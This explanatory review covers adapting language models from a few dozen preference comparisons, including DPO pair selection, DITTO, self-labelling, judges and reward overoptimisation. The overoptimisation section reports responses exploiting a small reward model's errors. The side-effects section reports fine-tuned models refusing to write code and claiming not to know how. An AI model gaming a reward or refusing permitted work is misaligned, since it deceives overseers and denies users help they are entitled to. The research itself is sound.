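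A language model simulated all the students by reading each one's profile and making the choices. Puech and colleagues derived the utilities from the same model's judgments. On 204 comparisons, the model agreed with two of the researchers 74% and 73% of the time, while they agreed with each other 70% of the time, so the simulation is reasonable. The size of the gain for real students is still unknown. CODuel only selects which instructions a model receives and doesn't retrain it. A shop owner could use CODuel only through a service with many other users.

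### Choosing pairs for training

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, ask which pairs will produce the best model after DPO. They choose all the pairs before collecting any answers, which suits an owner who wants to do the marking in one sitting. Under their assumptions, the trained model's shortfall from the best possible one is at most a constant times:

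$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I(\theta)\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

The matrix $\Sigma_D$ describes how much information the chosen pairs provide about each direction of weight change. It is the average of $g g^\top$ over the pairs, where $g$ is the gradient of a pair's DPO margin. The dagger marks a form of inverse. The matrix $I(\theta)$ describes how strongly a change in each direction affects the model's output. The design rule picks the mix of pairs that minimizes the trace, using the starting model's weights because the final ones aren't known yet. Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no method of learning from those pairs can improve on the upper bound by more than a constant factor.

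Suppose there are two independent directions, the first affects the output nine times as much as the second, and a share $p$ of the comparisons tests the first. Minimising the trace then means minimising $9/p + 1/(1-p)$. An even split gives 20. The best split puts three quarters of the comparisons on the first direction and gives 16, so an even split would need 25% more comparisons to match it. The rule also mostly avoids pairs of nearly identical replies, because their $g$ is close to zero. Pairs of this kind caused likelihood displacement in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

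The smallest test on a language model used 175 pairs to train GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, scored by a sentiment classifier. In one version, run 30 times, the rule selected 175 prompts out of 1,000. In the other, run 80 times, it selected one pair from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. In both versions, the selected pairs gave a better balance between positive sentiment and distance from the original model than pairs from the first 175 prompts or the first two responses. Those comparison pairs were arbitrary, so the test doesn't show whether the rule is better than other sensible rules.

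A larger test used 80,400 and 96,480 pairs to train Pythia-2.8B for dialogue. GPT-4.1 again rated the model trained on selected pairs higher. None of these experiments used a few dozen pairs. The review test comes closest to the owner's situation, but it used over four times as many pairs as the owner has. The mathematical guarantee holds only above a minimum number of comparisons, which grows with the number of trainable weights.

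*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit over random selection from a rule that picks the prompts on which the model is least certain what to write, then the pairs with the widest difference in DPO's implied score. The models had up to 7 billion weights and were trained on 10,000 pairs. When GPT-5-mini judged responses for harmlessness, random pairs gave higher win rates for all three models tested, by 3 to 19 points. The rule prevented some collapses in a fragile 2-billion-weight model, but each round of selection and training took 20 times as long as with random pairs.

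This is weaker evidence against selection at 40 pairs. Ten thousand random pairs will include nearly every kind of difference that matters, but 40 may miss several. Selection took about three minutes per round instead of nine seconds, which would hardly matter to someone selecting one batch. Oh and colleagues also tested only one selection rule, which favors wide differences, and it is disputed whether a rule should do that.

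### Close calls and obvious choices

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for asking about close pairs. They want a reward model that predicts the winner of every pair, so they ask about the pair whose winner is most in doubt. They measure doubt as the margin of error on the estimated score difference minus the size of that difference. A pair with an estimated difference of 2 ± 1.5 scores −0.5, so its winner is already clear. A pair with 0.2 ± 0.6 scores 0.4, so they ask about it first even though its margin of error is smaller.

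In their example, all but one of $d$ features have a weight of 1, and the last has a small weight $\epsilon$. A method that looks only at the margin of error needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ answers, while theirs needs $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 20 features and $\epsilon$ at 0.1, that is 2,000 against 120, ignoring constants and logarithms. But 100 of those 120 answers go toward the small weight. In practice, a score difference of 0.1 means that the better reply wins 52.5% of the time. The owner would need about 3,100 answers for an 80% chance of telling this from an even split, and would learn only which of two almost equally good replies is better.

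Close pairs also seem to work poorly for DPO. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* divided a large dataset into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each. The pairs with the widest gaps gave the best model and those with the narrowest gaps the worst. The closest pairs were still useful for SFT. Running DPO on the wider pairs and then SFT on the preferred responses from the 7,387 closest raised the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4%, but lowered the score on Arena-Hard from 20.4% to 16.6%. Moving more pairs from DPO to SFT removed the gain on AlpacaEval 2.

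The owner shouldn't expect the same benefit from SFT. In a public dataset, both responses in a close pair may be very good and worth imitating. When both come from the owner's model and are about equally good, imitating the winner is little better than imitating a random draft. That study also measured gaps using ratings from language models, which may not match what a person finds hard to decide.

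Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, calculate which pair would do the most good in a DPO update. They compare the direction of the update with the direction that would raise the average quality $q$ of the model's responses for that user. If the gradients of different responses are about equally long and nearly perpendicular, the benefit is proportional to:

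$$\sigma(-m)\,(q_w - q_l)$$

The first factor is the weight that DPO gives a pair with margin $m$. A pair with a quality gap of 0.3 that the model already ranks correctly, with a margin of 2, scores 0.04. A pair with a gap of 0.2 that the model ranks incorrectly, with a margin of −1, scores 0.15, so it is the better one to ask about. A pair with a gap of 0.02 can never score more than 0.02.

On product reviews by 50 users, pairs chosen this way gave a ROUGE-1 score (a measure of word overlap with what the user wrote) of 0.499. Choosing by the quality gap alone gave 0.496, and the best competing method reached 0.464, so most of the improvement came from wide gaps. However, Jin and colleagues measured quality with the same kind of overlap, so they knew every candidate's quality before choosing a pair. Their rule can be used to build training pairs from an existing score, such as one fitted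 to the owner's marks, but not to discover what the owner likes.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "close" in two senses. A pair can be close because nobody can predict the owner's answer, or because the owner doesn't much care. The owner in the earlier example is equally likely to care only about length or only about plainness, and picks the reply that is better on that quality 85% of the time.

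| Pair | Chance that the first reply wins, if only length matters | If only plainness matters | Information about which one matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and plain against long and formal | 85% | 85% | 0 bits |
| Two near-copies | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Short and formal against long and plain | 85% | 15% | 0.39 bits |

A pair of nearly identical replies is as useless here as the pair with an obvious winner. In the third pair, either reply seems equally likely to win before the owner is asked, but the owner clearly prefers one. The two replies also differ greatly, which suits DPO.

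To find such pairs, the owner could have the model write ten drafts for each e-mail and sort them by length and formality. But a selection rule can only be based on differences that somebody has thought to measure. The missing prices, for example, were noticed only because of six ordinary pairs. So it makes sense to choose perhaps half of the 40 pairs at random. The random half also gives a fair estimate of how often the owner prefers the shorter of two ordinary drafts, which the selected half can't give.

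## Making more comparisons from a few examples

A computer can produce thousands more pairs without asking the shop owner anything. The labels for these pairs come from a rule, such as "the owner's own text beats anything the model writes", or from a model. The owner never sees the pairs, so the labels contain no new information about the owner. If the owner's 40 marks carry at most 40 bits, 10,000 labels computed from those marks also carry at most 40 bits about the owner in total. The extra pairs can still help, because they apply what the seed (the small set of real judgments or examples) contains to new drafts and e-mails. They can also add information from elsewhere, such as what a larger model has learned about good writing.

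### Ranking a person's text above the model's

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO, which starts from fewer than ten demonstrations and no comparisons. DITTO assumes that a person's demonstration is better than whatever the model would write for the same prompt, so every draft from the model yields another comparison, with the demonstration as the preferred response.

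DITTO begins with a brief warm start on the demonstrations, which stops once the loss on a batch has fallen to about 1. The warm-started model then writes ten drafts for each prompt. After ten DPO updates, the partly trained model writes ten more, and this continues for 40 updates in all. DITTO ranks the text by where it came from:

$$\text{demonstrations} \succ \text{latest drafts} \succ \cdots \succ \text{first drafts}$$

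With seven demonstrations, four rounds produce 280 drafts. Pairing each demonstration with the drafts for its prompt gives 280 comparisons, and pairing later drafts with earlier ones gives up to 4,200 more. In each batch of about 24 comparisons, 70% pair a demonstration with one of the latest drafts, 20% pair a demonstration with an older draft, and 10% pair a later draft with an earlier one. DPO uses the warm-started model as its reference throughout.

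These pairs show how the person's writing differs from the model's. Features they share, such as greeting the customer by name, appear on both sides of each pair and largely cancel out.

The ranking can be wrong because later drafts are not always better than earlier ones. In one test, the second round scored slightly below the first. Shaikh and colleagues also suggest using responses that the person preferred in the past as demonstrations, but this would work badly with the shop owner's unedited winners. A reply that won one comparison beats a fresh draft from the same model only two times in three, so a third of the first batch of labels would be wrong. Once the model wrote as well as the winners, half the labels would be wrong. The owner should edit a few replies until they are better than the model's drafts.

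### What DITTO achieved

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on 20 authors, ten who wrote e-mails and blog posts and ten who wrote news articles. They used seven texts by each author to train Mistral 7B Instruct, a model far weaker than current ones. GPT-4 then chose which of two generated texts was more like a real text by the author. The table gives each method's average win rate against all the others. SPIN is a similar method that was designed for thousands of demonstrations and updates its reference model every round.

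| Method | E-mails and blog posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.9% | 19.4% |
| Mistral, examples in the prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4, examples in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |

DITTO was also more consistent than SFT. Across the ten e-mail and blog authors, SFT's win rate ranged from 18% to 86%, while DITTO's ranged from 58% to 82%. But on those texts, DITTO's lead over GPT-4 with examples in its prompt was not statistically significant, and a current model might use the examples better than GPT-4 did.

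A study with 16 people gave similar results. Each person wrote or edited four e-mails, then made 20 blind comparisons of e-mails on new subjects. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons and SFT 55.5%. GPT-4 won 51.6% with the person's e-mails in its prompt, 46.9% with instructions the person had written and refined, and 27.3% with neither. Each method was in 128 comparisons, which gives DITTO a confidence interval of about 60% to 76%. The real interval is somewhat wider because each person contributed eight of those comparisons. Many participants were PhD students used to prompting language models, yet they had trouble describing what they wanted, which is a reason not to rely on written instructions alone.

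Shaikh and colleagues then removed parts of the method and tested it again on the e-mails and blog posts.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full DITTO | 70.1% |
| No comparisons between later and earlier drafts | 68.1% |
| No comparisons with older drafts | 63.6% |
| All drafts written before DPO begins | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated every round | 45.8% |

They suspect that updating the reference causes overfitting, which the DPO loss may explain. When the current model becomes the reference, every margin returns to zero and every pair regains its full weight of 0.5, so the model keeps moving away from drafts it has already learned to avoid.

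The first few demonstrations mattered most. Going from one to three raised the win rate by 11.9% of its starting value, and going from one to seven raised it by 15.4%. Training with DITTO on seven demonstrations took 15 minutes, compared with two minutes for SFT, and the model lost some of its coding ability. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) uses DITTO only in the low-data part of its experiments.

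### Four demonstrations against 500 comparisons

Shaikh and colleagues also compared demonstrations with pairwise comparisons directly. One of the paper's authors wrote four short e-mails, two about an ice cream social and two about a cancelled seminar, and chose the better response in each of 500 pairs from Mistral. The researchers trained one model on the four e-mails with DITTO and others on up to 500 of the pairs with DPO.

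Training on 500 comparisons of responses from the original Mistral brought the model no closer to DITTO's. Comparisons of responses from a Mistral warm-started on the four e-mails helped, but matching DITTO would still have taken more than 500.

All these data came from a single author, and each win rate came from only 20 comparisons. A 10–10 tie would have been compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. The test therefore can't establish how many comparisons a demonstration is worth. The author's style was also unusually hard to teach through comparisons. The e-mails were full of jokes, capital letters and deliberate misspellings, which a chat model of that time would rarely have produced, and a model learns little about that style from choices between two polite, formal drafts.

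The shop owner wants something the model already writes fairly often, so comparisons should work better, as Qian's 89 pairs did. But demonstrations could save time, since marking 500 pairs takes over four hours and writing four short e-mails might take 20 minutes. If the true figure were 50 pairs rather than 500, the two would take about equally long.

### A model that labels its own pairs

DITTO needs the person to write something. Spread Preference Annotation (SPA), which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, developed, needs only comparisons. It first trains a model on the seed comparisons with DPO. The trained model then writes two responses to each of many new prompts and labels the pairs itself, using the score implicit in DPO:

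$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_{\text{now}}(y_1\mid x)}{p_{\text{start}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_{\text{now}}(y_2\mid x)}{p_{\text{start}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{now}}$ is the latest model and $p_{\text{start}}$ is the model before any preference training. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of one new reply by 3 nats and lowered another's by 2 nats. With beta at 0.1, the first reply has a 62% chance of being better, so SPA labels it as preferred. DPO then trains on the new labels, and the process repeats with new prompts.

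A 62% chance is weak evidence, so SPA trains on the 10% of pairs with the least certain labels as if each label had a 10% chance of being reversed, as in conservative DPO. To estimate certainty, it approximates a model with more training by exaggerating the difference between the current model and its reference.

Kim and colleagues used 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback as the seed and the prompts from the other 58,000 for three rounds of self-labelling. They describe the seed labels as human, but GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's ratings. The starting model, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral that had already been through SFT, had a length-corrected score of 7.6% on AlpacaEval 2. DPO on the seed alone raised this to 9.0%, and SPA, their self-labelling method, raised it to 15.4%. A model trained with DPO on the full dataset scored 11.8%.

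The benefit depended on the size of the seed. These scores are from after two rounds:

| Seed comparisons | DPO on the seed alone | SPA |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| About 1,000 | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 2,000 | 9.0% | 16.2% |
| About 6,000 | 11.4% | 18.5% |

Even the smallest seed was about 12 times the size of the shop owner's. The cautious treatment of doubtful labels added only 1 point to the final score. Scores varied by more than that across three different seeds of 2,000 pairs, from 13.8% to 16.4%, so the value of the treatment is uncertain.

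SPA can also run without a seed. Kim and colleagues took a published instruction-tuned Mistral and labelled pairs by how much its log-probabilities differed from the base model's. The model's score rose from 10.1% to 11.6%. The labels came entirely from what earlier training had taught the model about good answers, which suggests that some of SPA's gain in the main experiment also came from that training rather than from the seed. This helps with general quality, but not with a shop owner's private taste, which earlier training didn't teach the model.

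The choice of $p_{\text{start}}$ also matters. After one round, further training of the same model gave a score of 15.1% with labels based on the change since the beginning, 13.7% with labels based only on the change since the previous round, and 12.8% with labels that favoured the more probable response. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies this last kind of label in theory and finds that it moves probability towards responses that were already likely. Such labels can make a model more consistent, but the owner's marks affect them only through the model's current habits.

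### Learning from text without labels

Later work has mostly kept large seeds. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (2025), a direct successor to SPA, again began with 2,000 labelled pairs. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) used fewer, with 611 general pairs and 125 pairs about business. Its method, SSPO, labels single responses from existing datasets instead of having the model write new pairs. It finds the score threshold that best separates winners from losers in the seed, then labels responses above the threshold as good and those below it as bad. Training relies on the seed at first and gradually gives more weight to the new labels.

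With 611 seed pairs and about 20,800 unlabelled responses, Mistral 7B scored 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with SSPO, compared with 18.2% with SPA and 17.0% with DPO. With Llama 3 8B, SSPO's lead over SPA was only 1.4 points. Some of the improvement probably came from the unlabelled text, which consisted of good example answers. In one case, the trained model explained how to sew on a button in the same step-by-step format as an answer in that text. The shop owner could use old replies to customers as the unlabelled text, if they are worth imitating.

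Lee and colleagues also ran a small artificial test that resembles the owner's problem. Each prompt listed ten words, and the shortest word counted as better than the longest. They used 10, 50 or 100 labelled pairs, along with 1,000 unlabelled examples.

| Labels | Method | 10 pairs | 50 pairs | 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | DPO | 74.3% | 77.7% | 84.6% |
| All correct | SSPO | 84.1% | 87.9% | 96.0% |
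| Half flipped | DPO | 57.1% | 56.7% | 55.4% |
| Half flipped | SSPO | 75.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% |

In the last row, a random half of the labels are wrong, so they carry no information about whether short words are better. Yet SSPO reached 75.7% accuracy with ten of them. Luck or some bias in the method must explain this, and the same bias could have helped when the labels were correct. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) offers a possible reason. It found that reward models trained on pure noise ranked responses by length rather than scoring them randomly. A preference that depends on length is therefore a poor test of how much a method has learned from its seed.

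### How labelling errors feed back

Random label errors do less harm than systematic ones. At the start of DPO, every pair has the same weight, so flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random multiplies the expected update by $1-2\varepsilon$. With 20% of the labels flipped, the expected update is 60% as large but points in the same direction.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) proves the same result for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and tests it. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the rewards left the direction of the update intact. Flipping the same share by a rule, so that the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones got the wrong reward, destroyed that direction. The paper also shows why a larger batch doesn't help in the second case. Random errors partly cancel when training adds up the updates from many prompts, while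 errors with a common direction add up as fast as the useful signal.

In one model, the shared signal began to dominate at around 50 prompts. The owner's 40 pairs may therefore be too few for random mistakes to cancel, which thousands of machine-labelled pairs would fix. But a model that labels pairs with one learned score tends to repeat the same mistakes. Wilson and colleagues found that a learned reward model fell measurably short of correct rewards for this reason. Majority votes among a model's own answers did not, because the wrong answers to different mathematics problems had little in common.

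Suppose the owner's model has learned from the seed that shorter is better, but not that a reply must give the price. At first, 30% of its drafts omit the price. When only one draft in a pair omits it, that draft is usually shorter, so the model labels it as preferred 70% of the time, although the owner would always choose the other. If the model learned to imitate its preferred drafts perfectly, the share of drafts without a price would rise to 38% after one round, 48% after two and 58% after three. The model would grow more confident with each round, and nothing in its training data would contradict it.

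SPA's own results show signs of such a loop, though towards longer answers. The average response grew from 901 characters in the starting model to 1,802 after DPO on the seed and 2,749 after two rounds of self-labelling. Between the second and third rounds, the ordinary win rate rose from 19.9% to 21.1%, while the length-corrected win rate fell from 16.2% to 15.4%. Subtracting a length penalty from the score used for labelling cut the second-round average to 2,448 characters, but also lowered the length-corrected win rate by 1.8 points.

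In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), three of whom also worked on SPA, ran a simplified SPA for four rounds from a seed of 10,000 pairs. The reasons a reader might like a response drifted further from those in the seed-trained model, and the model became worse at recognising which of two answers was more honest or less harmful. To counter this, they had GPT-4o guess the reason behind each seed choice, such as conciseness or tone, and added instructions to the prompts in later rounds to keep each reason as common as it was in the seed. This gave a length-corrected score of 15.2% against SPA's 14.2%, with answers half as long. In the shop owner's case, 6 of the 40 choices were decided by missing information, so about 15% of the new pairs should be too.

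### When a separate judge helps

A separate LLM judge can break the loop if it has information the trained model lacks. The owner could give a large model a written description and some of the 40 marked pairs, then have it label a thousand new pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used a more elaborate version to build a large dataset. People carefully checked a small seed set, and for each new pair the system looked up similar checked examples to give the judge. For an e-mail about a repair bill, the owner could give the judge earlier choices that depended on a price.

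Kim and colleagues found that SPA's labels worked better than a judge's, but their judge was the same 7-billion-weight model, trained on the 2,000 seed pairs to pick the better response. Using that judge led to a score of 9.3%, and using PairRM, an outside reward model trained on about 500,000 comparisons, led to 11.9%. They think PairRM did worse than SPA because it stayed fixed while the model's responses became less like PairRM's training data. PairRM's runs had also started from a model without the seed training. When Kim, Yoon and colleagues gave both methods the same seed-trained start, SPA's lead was only 1.1 points. Neither comparison is much evidence about how a strong current model would do as a judge after reading the owner's description.

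In *TaP* (2025), language models agreed with people on 300 comparisons about as often as people agreed with one another, close to 80%, and 90% in the best case. The language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, which suggests that they share some errors, so adding more judges may do little to correct them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes one source of shared error, a tendency to reward surface features such as padding more than people do.

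The owner can check for this by marking 20 of the judge's pairs without seeing its labels, which takes ten minutes. If the owner and the judge disagree on four pairs that have nothing in common, the thousand labels are still usable. If the judge chose the more effusive reply in all four, it needs better instructions before training begins.

Judging every draft can also become expensive. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) cites this expense as a reason to ask a stronger model for one good answer per prompt instead. The small model then ranks its own answers using that answer as a fixed reference, much as DITTO uses a demonstration.

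### Picking two drafts out of many

Once a judge or a fitted score is available, as in FaST, the model can write many drafts for each e-mail, and the score can be used to pick two for training, usually the best and the worst. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that pairing the best with the worst stops working as the number of drafts grows. They generated 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model and trained on pairs from different points in the score range.

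Llama-3-8B-Instruct got a length-corrected score of 43.1% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on pairs of the best and worst responses. It got 48.2% when each pair had one response about two standard deviations above the average and one about two below, and 34.6% when the lower response was only one standard deviation below the upper one. Training on the best and worst responses reached the lowest loss but not the best results, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may also be broken in ways the model rarely repeats.

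Errors in a score fitted to 40 marks are another reason to avoid the extremes. If these errors vary as much as the drafts' true quality, half the apparent lead of the best-scoring draft out of 200 comes from error. That draft will often be one whose flaws the score misses, such as a very short one with no price. Choosing among five or ten drafts limits this effect.

*G-Zero* (2026) makes pairs without scoring quality. The model answers a question once with a hint and once without, and DPO trains it to prefer the answer written with the hint, so that it later needs no hint. The method keeps pairs with a small gap. This doesn't necessarily contradict Xiao and colleagues, because *G-Zero* measures the gap by how the model's log-probabilities change, not by a reward model's score. The shop owner could use "keep it short, and always give the price" as the hint and produce a pair for every old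 e-mail. These pairs would add the information in the hint to what the 40 marks contain.

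## Where rapid adaptation falls short of large-scale alignment

The shop owner could collect as many pairs as the developers of a general assistant use by labelling generated drafts, but the pairs would all be replies to customers and the labels would all reflect one person's taste. A general assistant has to behave acceptably towards millions of strangers, some of whom make rare or dangerous requests that the owner's e-mails don't contain.

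### The difference in scale

InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022) is the usual historical yardstick. Its reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, one of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses. Ranking four responses gives 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the total was between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

Recent reports give counts of the same order. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) lists 259,922 pairs in Dolci-Instruct-DPO, which the Olmo team released in 2025, and 61,135 in the older UltraFeedback. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two Japanese models trained on 154,561 and 144,131 pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a much larger set of 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated, but used it to train reward models.

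| Data | Comparisons | Multiple of the owner's 40 |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 200,000 to 1.2 million | 5,000 to 30,000 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,135 | 1,500 |
| Dolci-Instruct-DPO (2025) | 259,922 | 6,500 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | 40 million | 1 million |
| LLM-jp-4, smaller model (2026) | 154,561 | 3,900 |
| LLM-jp-4, larger model (2026) | 144,131 | 3,600 |

Many of the newer comparisons are automated. Liu and colleagues had the smaller LLM-jp-4 model write four responses to each prompt, scored them with another language model, gpt-oss-120b, and paired the best with the worst. At half a minute per pair, one person would need almost 1,300 hours to judge them all.

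### What the extra comparisons buy

The most obvious benefit of large-scale alignment is that its data covers more of the rare cases. Suppose one e-mail in 200 asks whether a damaged bicycle is safe to ride. There is an 82% chance that the owner's 40 e-mails include no such question, while a random sample of 150,000 would include about 750. Without an example, the trained model would probably answer the question as briefly as any other and could leave out the warning.

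Developers don't rely on random sampling to cover the most dangerous requests. Liu and colleagues drew most of their prompts from their SFT data but added a separate set about safety, and the judge scored those responses for safety instead of helpfulness. The safety set supplied 1,193 of the 154,561 pairs, or 0.8%. At that rate, a set of 40 pairs would contain, on average, about a third of a safety pair. The owner could add ten questions about damaged bicycles, which would help with that danger but not with dangers the owner hasn't thought of.

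Volume also averages out noise. A preference that holds only 55% of the time takes about 780 judgments to detect reliably, so a model can't learn it from 40 comparisons. Large datasets need this averaging because many of their labels are doubtful. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checked five open datasets with a separate reward model. In the four that weren't only about code, the reward model agreed with the label on 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreements must be the reward model's mistakes. Still, a mixture of the better pairs from all five datasets was 30% smaller than the best single dataset, and training on it gave better results on key benchmarks. Part of the volume therefore makes up for careless labelling, which an owner can avoid by marking 40 pairs attentively.

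A third benefit of large-scale alignment, having many raters, has become less certain. InstructGPT's contractors had different habits, which partly cancelled out. When one language model scores every response, its biases affect all the labels, so 150,000 machine-labelled pairs reflect a single rater's biases, just as the shop owner's 40 do.

### Reward models trained on too few comparisons

Developers who use reinforcement learning also need a reward model that remains reliable when training optimises heavily for high scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this reliability breaks down. Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model's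 responses against each small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

At first both scores rose. After a certain point the small model's score continued to rise while the large model's score fell, because the responses were exploiting the small model's errors. One of the two optimisation methods was best-of-n, in which the language model writes $n$ drafts and the reward model picks one. For this method, the true gain followed a simple curve:

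$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{o}}\, d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta_{\text{o}}$, which is unrelated to DPO's beta, describes how quickly over-optimisation sets in. With invented values of 1 and 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when $d$ is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 drafts, and falls to zero when $d$ is 4. A better reward model that lowered $\beta_{\text{o}}$ to 0.125 would raise the peak gain to 2.

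Gao and colleagues found that training reward models on more comparisons gave better true scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them gave correspondingly poor results. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times made no difference. Larger reward models needed nearly as many comparisons as smaller ones to pass the 2,000-comparison threshold, though the researchers note that this conflicts with some of their other internal results.

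The figure of 2,000 comes from reward models that were built on GPT-3 and had to learn what makes a good response to instructions of every kind, so it is not a general minimum. In the experiments of Thonet and colleagues, ordinary reward models needed only 50 to 64 choices to predict a simulated user's taste far better than chance. A narrow taste takes fewer comparisons to learn than general quality, and newer models have already learned more about good writing before this training starts.

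Later work has replaced the threshold with a smooth curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model each possible response as having a random quality with standard deviation $s$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the permitted KL divergence and $p$ the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt, the average gain can't exceed:

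$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

If $p$ is 0.1 and $K$ is large, the limit is 2.1 standard deviations with 40 comparisons and 4.5 with 150,000, so almost 4,000 times as much data roughly doubles it. Covering rare requests is therefore a stronger reason to collect so many comparisons than raising average quality, which is a fairly weak one.

The formula also suggests that $K$ should grow roughly in line with $\log(pM)$, since a smaller value wastes some of the data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. For 40 comparisons with $p$ at 0.1, $\log(pM)$ is 1.4 nats, the divergence from choosing the best of ten drafts. The theory is most exact for large numbers, so it only roughly supports the earlier advice to choose among five or ten drafts.

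Aouad and colleagues tested the curve with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a large reward model. The square root of $\log M$ accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gain, and for about 95% when simulated noise had flipped a third of the labels. Plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well. The low end of the range is weak evidence about small budgets, because each prompt supplied 300 comparisons and each update used 600, so the smallest run was one update on two prompts. The owner, by contrast, has 40 different prompts and can go over them several times.

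### Requests unlike the 40

A taste learned from examples can carry over to new topics. Shaikh and colleagues trained models on texts such as an essay about legalising marijuana and tested them on a question about the Catholic Church, or trained on an e-mail about a film and tested on one about a recipe. Their method, DITTO, still did well, but the training and test texts were the same kind of writing. Its gain over putting the examples in the prompt tended to be larger for authors whose own examples were similar to one another (correlation 0.42). There were at most 20 authors, so this could be chance, but it would make sense for consistent examples to be easier to learn from.

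The owner's pairs don't show which tasks a preference should apply to, and the LoRA matrices affect every response while they are switched on. If the pairs favour short responses and the owner asks the same model to summarise an insurance policy, the summary may be too short to include an important exclusion. The owner never compared two summaries, so the pairs contain no example of the owner rejecting such an omission.

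What a model learns from even a large preference dataset may transfer only partly to new cases. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* uses pairs of preferred and discouraged behaviours from 22 countries, and tests models on combinations of country and topic that don't appear in the training pairs. After DPO on 31,060 pairs, an LLM judge's score for the English answers of Jais, an Arabic-centred model with 7 billion weights, rose from 3.74 to 4.53 out of 5. The model's accuracy on English multiple-choice questions about the right behaviour rose much less, from 49.6% to 52.6%. Training on pairs about dress codes in Yemen can change how a model writes about customs generally, but it can't supply facts about customs in Oman.

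Long tasks are a harder case. Many models work as agents, taking a series of actions such as checking stock, ordering a part and booking a repair. Suppose a job takes 30 steps and the model gets each step right 99% of the time. It will complete 74% of jobs without an error. If training on short e-mails lowered its reliability to 97% per step, it would complete only 40%. A test on 50 e-mails would probably not reveal the change.

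Comparisons are also a slow way to teach multi-step agent tasks. A choice between two 30-step runs carries at most one bit of information, the same as a choice between two e-mails, and it doesn't identify which step made the difference. Reading both runs might take ten minutes, so the owner could compare only two pairs in the time that 40 pairs of e-mails took. The small-budget training experiments described earlier tested single responses, so it is unclear how well a few dozen comparisons work for agents. Aouad and colleagues expect over-optimisation to be worse in long-running agents but did not test this.

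### Side effects outside the task

Training on a handful of texts can damage unrelated abilities. Shaikh and colleagues noticed that models trained with DITTO often refused to write programs, and some replied that they had no idea how to write code. On HumanEval, a standard programming test, the original model solved 31% of the problems, while a model trained on one randomly chosen author's texts solved 13%.

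They fixed this by switching off the LoRA matrices when they weren't suitable. For each request, the original model saw the author's examples and decided whether to use the adapted version. The programming problems went to the original model, and the score fully recovered to 31% because LoRA never alters the original weights. But programming problems are easy to tell apart from e-mails. A reply to a customer who disputes a repair bill needs both the owner's style and correct arithmetic, and switching off LoRA would lose the style. The owner could instead have the original model work out the amount and the adapted version write the reply.

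Narrow preference data can cause similar losses on a larger scale. Djuhera and colleagues trained two models on a dataset that contained only code:

| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.9 | 70.7 | 72.7 | 84.5 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 55.0 | 45.1 | 59.2 | 59.6 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 60.4 | 53.4 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
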